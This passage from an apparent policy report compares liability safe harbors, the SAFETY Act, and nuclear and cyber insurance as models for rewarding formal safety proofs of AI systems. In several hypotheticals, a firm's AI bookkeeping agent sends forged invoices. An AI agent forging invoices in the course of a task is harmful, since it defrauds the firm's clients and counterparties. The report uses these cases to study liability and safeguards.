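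Hall gives the example of a doctor who follows a federal task force's advice and tells a low-risk patient that she needs a mammogram only every two years. Twenty months after her last one, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. Her expert says that annual screening would have caught it earlier. The doctor can get the case to a jury by presenting the guideline, without hiring an expert to rebut hers. If the patient had no expert and relied only on another organization's advice to screen every year, she would lose.

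Two prominent plaintiffs' lawyers, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, consider this one-sided. Hall replies that several approaches to the same medical problem may be reasonable, so following one can show care even though departing from it does not show negligence. This reasoning applies fairly well to proofs. A deployer that tests its agent thoroughly and limits what it can spend may have taken reasonable care without producing a proof. But Hall's argument for giving guidelines special weight depends on the deference courts show to professions, which an AI company would probably not receive. For courts to give a proof similar weight, a legislature would have to say so in a statute.

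### Ohio's defense for companies that lose data

Ohio applied the idea to data breaches. Governor John Kasich signed the Ohio Data Protection Act on 3 August 2018, according to *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a client note by the law firm Vorys. To qualify for the Act's legal defense, a business must have a written cybersecurity program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code also requires that the business comply with its program and that the program "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework.

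Cleveland State University's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity* counts ten such frameworks. Several come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) explains that businesses can also qualify by following rules they already follow, including the federal privacy laws for health care and finance and the payment card industry's security standard. The law therefore already required hospitals and banks to meet much of the condition, just as many of Maine's doctors already followed the guidelines.

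The Ohio defense covers tort claims over a data breach, but not contract claims or claims under other statutes. Suppose thieves steal the Social Security numbers of 10,000 workers from a payroll company. The workers might sue for negligence, breaking a contractual promise to protect their data, and violating a consumer protection statute. If the company's security program met the Ohio law's requirements, the company could defeat the negligence claim but would still face the other two. If the workers could recover the same losses through the contract claim, the defense might save the company very little.

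The company also has to prove that its program conformed. The act sets no minimum security standard, and NIST's best-known framework lists goals for a company to work toward but no threshold for meeting them. Experts for the two sides could disagree about whether, for example, annual staff training was enough for a company of that size. The company would then have to pay for much of the lawsuit before learning whether the defense worked. Many breach cases settle before that point, so the defense may lower the settlement without a court ever ruling on it.

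To find out whether Ohio's law improved security, researchers would need a comparison like the one in Maine. They would need to track companies in Ohio and in similar states before and after 2018, and count separately how many adopted a framework and how many lost data. Counts of reported breaches could mislead them, because a company that monitors its network more closely may discover breaches that others miss.

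### Utah, Connecticut and Texas

Other states kept the written program as the condition but changed the reward.

| Law | Who can use it | What a qualifying program earns | What injured people can still recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Businesses that hold personal data | A defense to tort claims over a breach | Damages under contracts and other statutes |
| Utah, 2021 | Anyone with a qualifying program | A defense to claims of inadequate security | Damages if the firm knew of the threat and failed to act in time |
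| Connecticut, 2021 | Businesses that hold personal data | No punitive damages in tort cases | Full compensation, and punitive damages for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas, 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | No exemplary damages | Full compensation |

Utah's defense is the broadest of the four because it covers more than tort claims. The state also offers separate defenses against claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify the people affected, if the company's program included suitable plans. The exception for known threats encourages companies to fix problems they discover, but it may also discourage them from looking closely. California's legislative staff similarly feared that deployers would avoid examining certified products.

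Connecticut's law protects companies only from punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant and not to compensate the victim. Connecticut courts generally reserve punitive damages in tort for reckless or intentional wrongdoing, and a company guilty of that would usually fall within the law's exception and lose the protection. The law therefore protects companies mostly from damages they were unlikely to face.

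Texas protects companies from exemplary (punitive) damages if they meet security requirements that depend on their size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures, such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees must meet the basic tier of a widely used list of security controls, and a larger one must conform to a full framework. This sliding scale keeps the requirements affordable. A proof requirement would be hard to scale this way, since verifying a program costs about the same whether its owner has 10 employees or 10,000.

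None of the four laws gives a company extra protection for a proof. A hospital could use a proof that its software lets only authorized staff open patient files as evidence that one of its safeguards works, but it would still need the rest of the written program. If the program already conformed without the proof, the law would give the hospital no further reason to buy one.

### The national plan and its end

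State breach laws protect organizations that hold data, most of which buy their software from someone else. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy paired new liability with a safe harbor for the companies that make the software. The White House pointed to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices, as one basis for the safe harbor, and said the conditions should change as new tools appear. It reasoned that even the best security programs cannot prevent every vulnerability.

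The plan needed an act of Congress, and Congress had not passed one when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. Without the new liability, software companies had little reason to want the safe harbor. The administration had also ordered stricter federal purchasing rules, under which software suppliers would submit evidence of their secure development practices for the government to check. President Trump canceled that requirement in June 2025.

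### Dempsey's split between products and processes

Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more detailed version in a 2024 paper for Lawfare. Under his version, a company's liability would depend on its product, but the company could be excused based on its process.

His design begins with a minimum standard for the product, which rules out certain known weaknesses. A default password shared by every router is an obvious candidate. A company that ships such a weakness would be liable however good its development process was. For flaws not covered by this standard, courts would ask whether the product was defective, much as they do for other products. Here a company could escape liability for hard-to-detect flaws if it had followed a set of sound development practices.

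The split addresses a weakness in each kind of standard. If process alone decided liability, a company with excellent records could ship a product with a default password without being liable. Judging only the product would leave companies unsure whether they were safe from lawsuits, because nobody can list every flaw that an attacker might discover. The minimum standard resembles Wood's use of the CWE catalogue to specify which flaws a proof must rule out, but Dempsey would not require a proof.

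His design would still leave companies with a good reason to buy some proofs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a router maker faces $500,000 a year in expected liability, $300,000 from weaknesses on the list and $200,000 from subtler flaws. A proof that the code has no memory errors costs $150,000 a year and removes $200,000 of the liability for listed weaknesses and $50,000 of the rest. The maker already follows the recommended practices.

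| Liability rule | What the maker owes without the proof | What the proof saves | Net of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | $500,000 | $250,000 | +$100,000 |
| Dempsey's safe harbor | $300,000 | $200,000 | +$50,000 |
| Safe harbor for everything, based on process | $0 | $0 | −$150,000 |

Under Dempsey's rule, good practices do not excuse the listed weaknesses, so the maker remains liable for the harm they cause. The maker buys the proof because it pays for itself by preventing that harm, not because any relief depends on it.

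### Why legislators chose processes

Lawmakers had practical reasons to reward processes. The Ohio State Bar Association describes a long struggle to improve private companies' security without "one-size-fits-all requirements". A written program can suit both a dental office and an insurance company. Other organizations had already written the frameworks and would keep revising them, so Ohio did not have to maintain its own technical standards. Those revisions matter, since Mello and Kachalia report that outdated guidelines were one explanation for the disappointing results of Maine's project.

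Processes also cover more of the ways companies lose data than proofs do. An employee may give a password to a caller who claims to be from the IT department, or email a spreadsheet to the wrong person. A framework can require training and limits on access, but a proof about the email program would prevent neither mistake. The company being sued usually didn't write the program and may not have its source code, so it couldn't prove anything about the program. These reasons are weaker for an AI developer, which controls its own code and can choose which components to verify.

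The disadvantage is that a company can follow a process and still ship a dangerous product. A framework may tell developers to review their code for memory errors, but a careful reviewer may miss one that a proof would have ruled out. A regulator may also have to rely on the company's records to learn how careful the review was, whereas it could check a proof itself.

A legislature could combine the two by letting a proof replace some steps in a process. If a framework required $60,000 a year of testing for memory errors, and a $150,000 proof made that testing unnecessary, the proof's net cost to the company would be $90,000 after one year. This would encourage proofs without excusing any additional harm. The legislature would have to limit the exemption to the code that the proof covers, since testing may still find bugs in the rest, as it did in lean-zip.

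## The SAFETY Act: capped liability for approved anti-terrorism technology

Under Ohio's law, a court decides after a breach whether a company's security program was good enough. Under the federal SAFETY Act of 2002, a government office makes a similar judgment in advance by reviewing evidence that a product or service helps against terrorism. If the office approves it, the law limits what the victims of an attack can recover from the seller, and the seller must carry insurance up to that limit. The Act therefore combines liability protection with insurance, and it assigns the review to the government, whereas Ball would assign it to private certifiers.

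Congress passed the Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it worried that fear of lawsuits would keep useful technology off the market. A company that earns a few thousand dollars from a bomb detector could face billions in claims if the detector misses a bomb. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explains how it runs the program in *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006).

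### Designation and certification

The first level of approval, designation, caps the seller's liability for an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance DHS requires, which it sets case by case. DHS can't require more insurance than the world market offers, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. The cap therefore depends partly on what insurers will sell, and may be far below the harm a failure could cause.

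Suppose DHS requires a maker of bomb detectors to carry $50 million of insurance, and a bomb that the detectors missed does $400 million of damage. The victims can recover at most $50 million from the maker. They must sue in federal court, where they can't win punitive damages, and the court reduces any award by whatever they receive from their own insurance or government benefits. DHS reads the Act as letting them sue only the maker, so the airport that used the detectors and the firms that supplied the parts would owe nothing for the detectors' failure.

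The second level, certification, goes beyond designation's cap on damages and comes close to immunity. It adds a presumption that the "government contractor defense" applies. Courts created this defense for companies that build equipment to the government's specifications, but under the Act a seller can write its own specifications and need not sell to the government. Victims can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller deliberately deceived DHS when it applied. If the maker was honest in its application but later learned that its detectors missed a common explosive, the presumption would still hold, and victims would probably get nothing from the maker.

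### What an applicant must show

For designation, DHS considers how well the technology works, what scientific studies show, how much liability the seller faces and whether the seller would hold the product back without protection. An applicant need not satisfy every criterion, and DHS decides how much weight to give each one. For certification, DHS also reviews the design to determine whether the product will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller must supply safety and hazard analyses.

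A Department of Homeland Security summary sheet ranks the evidence needed for each kind of approval, including a temporary one for technology that still needs testing. Separate guidance from the department links the levels to the technology's past use.

| Approval | Evidence | Protection | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing and evaluation | Potential, but little or no operational use | Liability cap for specified tests or deployments | Up to 3 years |
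| Designation | Proven effectiveness and some operational use | Liability cap | 5 to 8 years |
| Certification | Consistently proven effectiveness, often after substantial use | Liability cap and the presumed defense | Same as the designation |

"Proven" here refers to tests and experience, not mathematics.

DHS takes up to 30 days to check that an application is complete and then has 90 days to decide, which it can extend by 45. It can also ask for more information instead of deciding. The president of NextGen Security, a contractor, said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* that approval took his company two years.

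The paperwork is fairly cheap. The Department of Homeland Security's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates 80 hours for a designation application and another 40 for certification, at $100 an hour, or $12,000 for both. This excludes the cost of testing the product. DHS expects about 130 designation applications a year and puts its own yearly cost at $1.85 million, but the items it lists are for the application website and technical support, so the real cost of expert review must be higher.

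### More than a thousand awards

The program started slowly. DHS approved six technologies in its first sixteen months and 68 more in the next fourteen. FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) reports 240 awards by the end of 2008. According to HSToday, the total had passed 1,000 after about 15 years.

Many of the awards are for software, services or security programs rather than physical devices. The Department of Homeland Security's *Certifications* lists ten awards granted between February and June 2023. Two were for physical products (Boeing's reinforced cockpit doors and a line of metal detectors) and three were for software or control systems. Two went to firms that install or run security equipment, and two went to sports venues for their security programs. The last went to the American Petroleum Institute for a written standard on pipeline cybersecurity. The categories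 overlap because most of the products come with training or maintenance, and ten awards are too few to show how awards are distributed across the whole program.

The number of awards shows that firms will submit evidence to a government office in return for liability relief, but not that the relief produced technology that wouldn't otherwise exist. Some firms may apply mainly for marketing. NextGen's president said approval "really set us apart from everyone".

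### MGM and the Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, a gunman on the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into the crowd at an outdoor concert, killing 58 people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert venue. It had hired Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC) to provide security at the concert, and CSC, not MGM, held the SAFETY Act approval.

In July 2018 MGM sued victims of the Las Vegas shooting, asking a federal court to declare that it was not liable. It sought no money from them, as Snopes explained. MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018) reported more than 800 defendants in California and more than 200 in Nevada, all of whom had sued MGM or threatened to.

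MGM argued that the shooting was an act of terrorism and that CSC's approved services were used against it. The Act allows claims only against the seller of an approved service, so under this argument the victims could sue CSC but not MGM, its customer. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described this as a claim to protection "by extension".

The argument had some support because the regulations bar victims from suing buyers over an approved technology's performance. But DHS had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, asked whether it would. In addition, the approval covered CSC's work at the concert, while the gunman fired from MGM's hotel. According to PSPA's *Safety Act Designation*, a user of approved technology remains responsible for its own negligence, such as failing to notice a guest bringing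 in an arsenal. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, called the case the first test of the Act and thought MGM was stretching it "far too broad".

No court decided the question. *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, by Munger, Tolles & Olson, which represented MGM, says the settlement resolved virtually all the claims, which came from more than 4,400 people. In 2020, a Nevada judge approved payments of $800 million, of which MGM's insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million.

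That comes to about $180,000 per claimant. If MGM had won and CSC's required insurance had been, say, $100 million, the average would have been at most $23,000. If CSC had also used the government contractor defense successfully, the claimants might have received nothing from either company.

An AI deployer could try the same argument. Suppose the bookkeeping firm bought a sandbox that a government office had approved based on a proof, and the firm's agent then sent a forged invoice. The firm might claim that the sandbox's approval also protected the firm from liability, although the sandbox was never meant to stop forged invoices. A statute could prevent this by protecting customers only against claims that the approved component failed.

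### How an office would judge a proof

A formal proof fits one part of the certification test almost exactly, because the office could rerun the proof checker to confirm that a program conforms to its specification. The office would still need experts to decide whether the specification made the system safe for its intended use, and to weigh the proof's assumptions. If the sandbox's proof assumes that the operating system enforces file permissions, the office could accept that assumption, ask for evidence, or require a proof of the operating system as well.

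DHS's reliance on past use would put newly verified technology at a disadvantage. Under its guidance, a verified sandbox with no customers would normally start with the temporary approval, however strong its theorem. Some caution is reasonable, because use can reveal a false assumption in the proof. But if DHS gave a proof no more weight than ordinary laboratory tests, the program would give firms little reason to produce one. An AI statute would have to specify how much operating experience a proof can replace.

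An office could save work by approving a specification once for many sellers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already does something similar with "block designations", which cover any qualified seller of a technology that meets an established standard. DHS's *Block Designations* lists one for companies at the highest tier of a customs security program. For AI, the office could publish a specification for a sandbox and approve any firm that submitted a valid proof that its sandbox met it. Because the office would write the specification, firms could not choose a trivial property to prove.

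DHS treats the whole application as confidential, which reassures sellers but would be a poor rule for proofs. The bookkeeping firm's clients need to know what has been proved and under what assumptions, because they bear the losses the proof doesn't cover. An AI office could publish the specification and assumptions while keeping the source code secret.

### When an approved system changes

Under an earlier DHS rule, a seller automatically lost protection if it made a "significant modification" to an approved product without approval. Companies complained that after an attack, a victim's lawyer could point to a routine change and argue that the protection had lapsed years before. The American Bar Association's contract law section asked DHS to make any termination apply only to later deployments.

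DHS largely agreed. Under the 2006 regulations, a seller needn't report a change if the product still fits the description in its approval. The seller must notify DHS of any other change, and the modified product is covered if DHS doesn't respond within 60 days. Approval never lapses automatically or retroactively, and products sold before it expires stay protected.

These rules suit cockpit doors better than AI agents. A firm that updates its agent weekly would release about eight more versions while DHS considered one. DHS estimates that a modification notice takes 10 hours to prepare, so weekly notices would cost the firm $52,000 a year, more than a third of the $150,000 it pays for its proof. DHS expects only 20 notices a year from all sellers combined.

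A proof is a better test of whether an update matters. The statute could protect a new version only if the checker accepts a proof that the version meets the approved specification. The firm could run that check before each release, and the office could repeat it later. If an update broke the proof, the new version would have no protection until the checker accepted a repaired proof, but earlier versions would keep theirs.

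This wouldn't catch every dangerous update. The sandbox's proof may stay valid no matter which model runs inside it, so if the firm installed a new model that forges more invoices, the checker would still accept the proof. The office would need a separate rule for model changes, perhaps a fresh review or a short-term approval that it could withdraw at any time, as DHS can with its temporary approvals.

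Under the DHS regulations, a seller keeps its protection even if a buyer alters the product without the seller's consent. If the same rule covered AI models that anyone can download, a developer could keep its liability cap after users removed the safeguards that qualified it for the cap.

A hosted AI service also has no obvious date of sale. DHS protects sales made before an approval ends, but a client may use the same agent for years under one subscription. A legislature would have to decide whether each renewal, or even each use, counts as a new sale.

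### Who pays above the cap

The SAFETY Act creates no fund for losses above the cap. They fall on the victims, on their own insurers and on public benefits.

Suppose an AI version of the Act capped the bookkeeping firm's liability at $5 million in return for its $150,000 proof. The proof lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2 percent to 0.8 percent, and the cap halves what the firm would owe for that loss. Its expected liability falls from $200,000 to $40,000 a year, a saving of $160,000, which is slightly more than the proof costs. But the firm must also buy insurance, which would cost about $62,000 at the same ratio of claims to premiums as before. A firm that had been uninsured would lose about $12,000 a year by taking part, while one that had been paying $308,000 for full cover would gain about $96,000.

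Insurers still bear some risk when a technology is designated, because designation only caps the seller's liability, but they bear very little once it is certified. SecurityInfoWatch claims, without giving figures, that certification has reduced sellers' premiums. Premiums could fall even if certified products worked no better than others, because an insurer expects to pay less when the law protects its customer.

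For a catastrophe, the SAFETY Act's rule that victims can sue only the seller may matter more than its cap on liability. In the earlier example, joint liability gave the cloud host a reason to insist on a safety proof, and the Act's rule would remove that reason.

### Extending the model to AI

Some AI security software could probably seek approval under the Act already, since DHS accepts software and cybersecurity tools. But the protection would apply only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, which excludes most of the ways an AI system might hurt someone. The Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* calls for the government to clarify that the Act covers cybersecurity products. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, assumes that the duty of care can rest on standards and reasonable practice, informed by expert knowledge of the risks.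 Government approval could serve as evidence that a developer met such a standard, without capping damages.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports having the government conduct the first reviews, though it does not propose a liability cap. It argues that no independent private market for AI assurance exists yet, so the government must initially provide the service.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for strict liability instead. In a summary of its model bill, it says that the most powerful AI companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care, and that they use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. The SAFETY Act's approach would partly address the second complaint, because those smaller firms could not be sued over an approved model's failures. They would then have a reason to buy approved products,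 which would give developers a reason to get approval. But capping liability would make the first problem worse by reducing what a careless developer has to pay.

Another objection comes from DHS's own economic analysis, which acknowledged that liability protection might bring more anti-terrorism technologies to market but lower their average effectiveness. Congress could accept that tradeoff because it wanted more of these technologies in use. AI companies already deploy their products without a liability cap, so an AI version of the Act would be worthwhile only if it led them to add safeguards. DHS asks whether a company would withhold its product without liability protection, but the office running the AI version would need to ask whether the company would skip the safety proof.

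## Nuclear and cyber insurers: how demonstrated safety is priced

The SAFETY Act makes sellers buy insurance, but a government office judges whether their products work. In nuclear power, insurers send their own engineers to inspect the plants they cover and set premiums partly on what the engineers find. Cyber insurers have mostly relied on customers' answers to questionnaires. Comparing the two markets helps show when an insurer would notice a formal proof and charge less because of it.

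### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for people harmed by an American nuclear accident and requires operators to arrange cover in layers. The operator of a large reactor buys the first layer from private insurers. According to the American Nuclear Society, the required amount rose from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer, whichever one had the accident. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts 95 reactors in this second layer.

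| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's insurers | $500 million |
| Second | All operators, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Extra charge if a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers | All operators, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |

If an accident did $3 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the operators would share the other $2.5 billion, about $26 million per reactor. If it did $50 billion of damage, as in the earlier example of a judgment-proof AI developer, the layers would cover about a third of it, which is about 16 times what the developer could have paid from its $1 billion in assets. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

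In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, recommends that AI catastrophes fall under the same kind of strict, exclusive and limited liability as nuclear accidents. Exclusive liability directs all claims to one party, and limited liability caps the total. The SAFETY Act has both features, but it caps liability at a single seller's insurance coverage, while Price-Anderson draws on funds from the whole nuclear industry.

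The second layer gives each operator a reason to worry about how the others run their plants. It doesn't reward safety directly, because the maximum charge is the same for the best and worst reactors. Friedman's plan for frontier AI firms to cover one another's excess losses would instead charge riskier firms more.

### Insurers with their own engineers

All the first-layer cover comes from one pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), in which 21 insurance companies share the risk. Damage to the plants themselves is insured separately. According to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders.

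Engineers at American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect plants, review accidents and near-accidents, and evaluate planned modifications. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* explains that the inspections inform underwriting and premiums and lead to recommendations for reducing risk. The engineers also assess new reactor projects. In *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, the host says that this kind of review helps determine whether such projects go ahead.

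NEIL employs nuclear engineers too, and its members have money at stake in one another's safety. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that after heavy losses NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it has never done so. NEIL also requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

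### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), citing an earlier work, report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that nuclear insurers have long offered premium differences of up to about 40 percent based on engineering safety reports. Their one-sentence account doesn't specify whether 40 percent is the gap between the best and worst plants or the largest discount from a standard rate, or whether the figure applies to liability insurance, property insurance or both.

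*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that ANI's inspectors give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which raises or lowers its premium. Trout cites a 2022 study by J. E. Gudgel of insurers as private regulators. There is therefore better evidence that a safety-based premium exists than there is for its exact size.

Even the full 40 percent would be a small sum for a nuclear plant. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* puts the average liability premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, so the difference would be about $440,000 a year. The more expensive of the bookkeeping firm's two proofs costs more than twice that, at $1 million a year, and a plant is a much larger business than the firm.

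ANI's influence probably comes more from its market position than from its discounts. The law requires operators to have cover, and ANI believed it was the only American source of third-party nuclear liability insurance (American Nuclear Insurers, 2021). An operator that ignored ANI's recommendations would therefore have no other American insurer to turn to.

Some evidence suggests that nuclear insurers understood the risk well. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout reports that by the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report of the time put it at once in 20,000. For 95 reactors, those rates mean one incident about every four years and every 210 years, respectively. The insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude, although they had very little data.

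Trout adds that critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and credits insurers with a good part of the decline. But government inspectors and the industry's own institute were working on the same plants, so we can't tell from the overall decline how much the insurers contributed.

### What cyber insurers ask

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits over stolen data. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report such thefts, and people who learned that their data had been stolen began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average company with a breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs, slightly more than the $990,000 it spent finding and investigating the breach. Insurers first covered legal costs and later added other losses, such as those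 from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays.

An applicant for cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire about its security, including whether it encrypts its data, installs security updates regularly and has a plan for responding to an attack. Some insurers require particular controls, above all multi-factor authentication, in which users log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

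A company can answer yes on the form and still have weak security. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it may encrypt its data badly, or turn on multi-factor authentication but forget some old accounts. The form could also fail to show that the bookkeeping firm has stronger safeguards than a competitor. If it asked whether the firm restricts which files its AI agent can change, the firm could truthfully answer yes, but so could a competitor that had typed the restriction into a settings file and never tested it. The insurer would have no reason to charge them differently.

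Schwarcz and Wolff report that most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because security is hard to assess, but Trout and colleagues write that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts. Both can be right if revenue and industry determine most of the premium and a few familiar security controls adjust it. A safety proof would earn a discount only if the insurer recognized it as one of those controls, and the questions Schwarcz and Wolff list are about how a company runs its systems rather than how the software was built.

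### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to fail

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, use the history of cyber insurance to argue that insurance won't make AI safer. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. It hoped that insurers would use their claims records to learn which precautions worked, then give discounts to companies that took them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it did little to improve security.

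They give three main reasons. First, insurers lacked good data. Many companies kept attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Insurers sometimes avoided collecting details because people suing their customers might obtain the reports. Insurers then failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, which led to steep increases in premiums.

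Second, examining a large company's computers takes time and expertise that insurers were unwilling to pay for. Third, many customers depend on the same operating systems and cloud providers, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. To protect themselves, insurers limited how much cover they sold and excluded some catastrophes, such as attacks by foreign governments.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all three problems to recur with AI. Few companies report harm from AI, the technology changes quickly, and most products depend on a handful of models. If insurers again set premiums by size and industry, spending money on safety won't lower a company's premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want regulators to require audits, tests and reports of harm now rather than wait for insurers to act.

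An insurer might not need a sophisticated model to do some good. In a 2025 IBM study, 97 percent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system had no access controls for their AI, so an insurer could start by requiring those. The figure doesn't show how much the controls would help, though, because they may be just as rare among companies that had no breach.

The second reason matters most for proofs. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* similarly identifies the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI as insurers not being able to see what their customers are doing. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' controls. A proof would give an insurer something it can verify, since running the checker again takes little effort.

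Proofs would also help insurers when attacks change. A record of past claims becomes less useful when attackers find new methods, but the xv6 sandbox theorem holds for any program run inside the sandbox. An insurer would still have to keep checking that the proof's assumptions hold, but that is easier than predicting what every attacker will try.

### Trout's reply

Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about what insurers can do, although he accepts that insurers will do it only with help from governments. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has a professional interest in the question. He completed the research before joining, and the company didn't fund it.

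He argues that cyber insurers have begun to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that can already see those customers' security settings. They also largely agree on which controls to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers.

Trout also thinks that crude premiums are better than none. A company that uses AI more widely will pay more, so it has a reason to limit risky uses even if its insurer can't tell how careful it is. If the bookkeeping firm's premium rose with the number of payments its agent made, for example, the firm might let the agent handle only small ones. But the premium would be the same with or without the proof, and Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers who ignore precautions lose an important way to encourage them.

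Trout cites cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, as evidence that they can price risk. It was just 32.4 percent in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. He blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which gave criminals new opportunities. The loss ratio shows that the business as a whole is profitable but, as Trout acknowledges, it is little evidence of whether insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones.

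His later paper with Koyejo and others is more critical of insurers in its account of the same losses. Insurers competing for customers had been reluctant to demand precautions, and the paper argues that requiring multi-factor authentication earlier might have reduced the surge in ransomware. The pandemic and the missing precautions could both have contributed to the losses.

Both sides see a danger that a liability insurer will reduce its costs by making harm harder to prove in court rather than by preventing it. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, so that the findings couldn't become evidence of negligence. Such secrecy would be especially bad for formal verification, because people who write specifications need to know how earlier systems failed. Trout proposes strict liability, which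 would give companies much less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness, and laws that require companies to disclose incidents.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2025 article may help explain why nuclear insurers seem to have done better. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, so it can reduce harm overall only if something already makes firms less careful than they should be and the insurer can correct it.

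The AI developer with $1 billion in assets meets the first condition, because it ignores most of the $50 billion in harm it might cause. Trout also lists other distortions, such as a race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps competitors who didn't pay for it. But if the bookkeeping firm already pays for all the harm it causes, insurance can't make it more careful than it should be, and may make it less careful. Trout expects insurers to do the least good where customers are the victims, since customers who know about a danger can take their business elsewhere.

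Whether the insurer can correct the problem depends largely on the market.

| | Nuclear power | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Operators of 95 reactors | Companies of many sizes and industries |
| Typical cover | $500 million of liability cover | Small limits, or exclusions for catastrophes |
| Insurers | One liability pool and one main property mutual | Many competitors |
| How they check | Inspections by engineers | Questionnaires, and more recently scans |
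| Main cause of loss | Accidents | Deliberate attacks |

An insurer with few customers and large policies can afford to study each customer. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The bookkeeping firm wants only $10 million of cover. If an expert charged $20,000 to read its specification, the fee would be hard to justify on a $50,000 premium, but ANI could easily afford to spend that much on a plant.

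Competition also discourages close inspection. Suppose one insurer pays for the expert, decides the proof is good and offers the bookkeeping firm a discount. A rival can guess the proof passed and offer the same discount without paying for a review. ANI doesn't have this problem because it has no rival for its liability cover. Trout also cites research finding that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

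Studies of other kinds of insurance mostly fit this account. Trout finds that pollution insurance seems to reduce catastrophic accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases small, frequent ones. He also cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, and they became 30 percent safer once monitoring began. Ideally, a discount for proofs would lead firms to improve in the same way, although producing a proof demands far more of a firm than braking gently does of a driver.

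A monopoly insurer can also hold safety back. Under negligence law, courts often judge a firm by what its industry normally does. If a single insurer covered every AI deployer and one deployer proved its sandbox correct, a court might expect proofs from the others, as Judge Hand expected radios on tugboats. The insurer would then face more successful claims against its other customers. Trout warns that such an insurer might resist better safety standards, and prefers strict liability partly for this reason. He would combine it with compulsory catastrophe insurance for the leading AI developers.

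### Which proofs a discount would pay for

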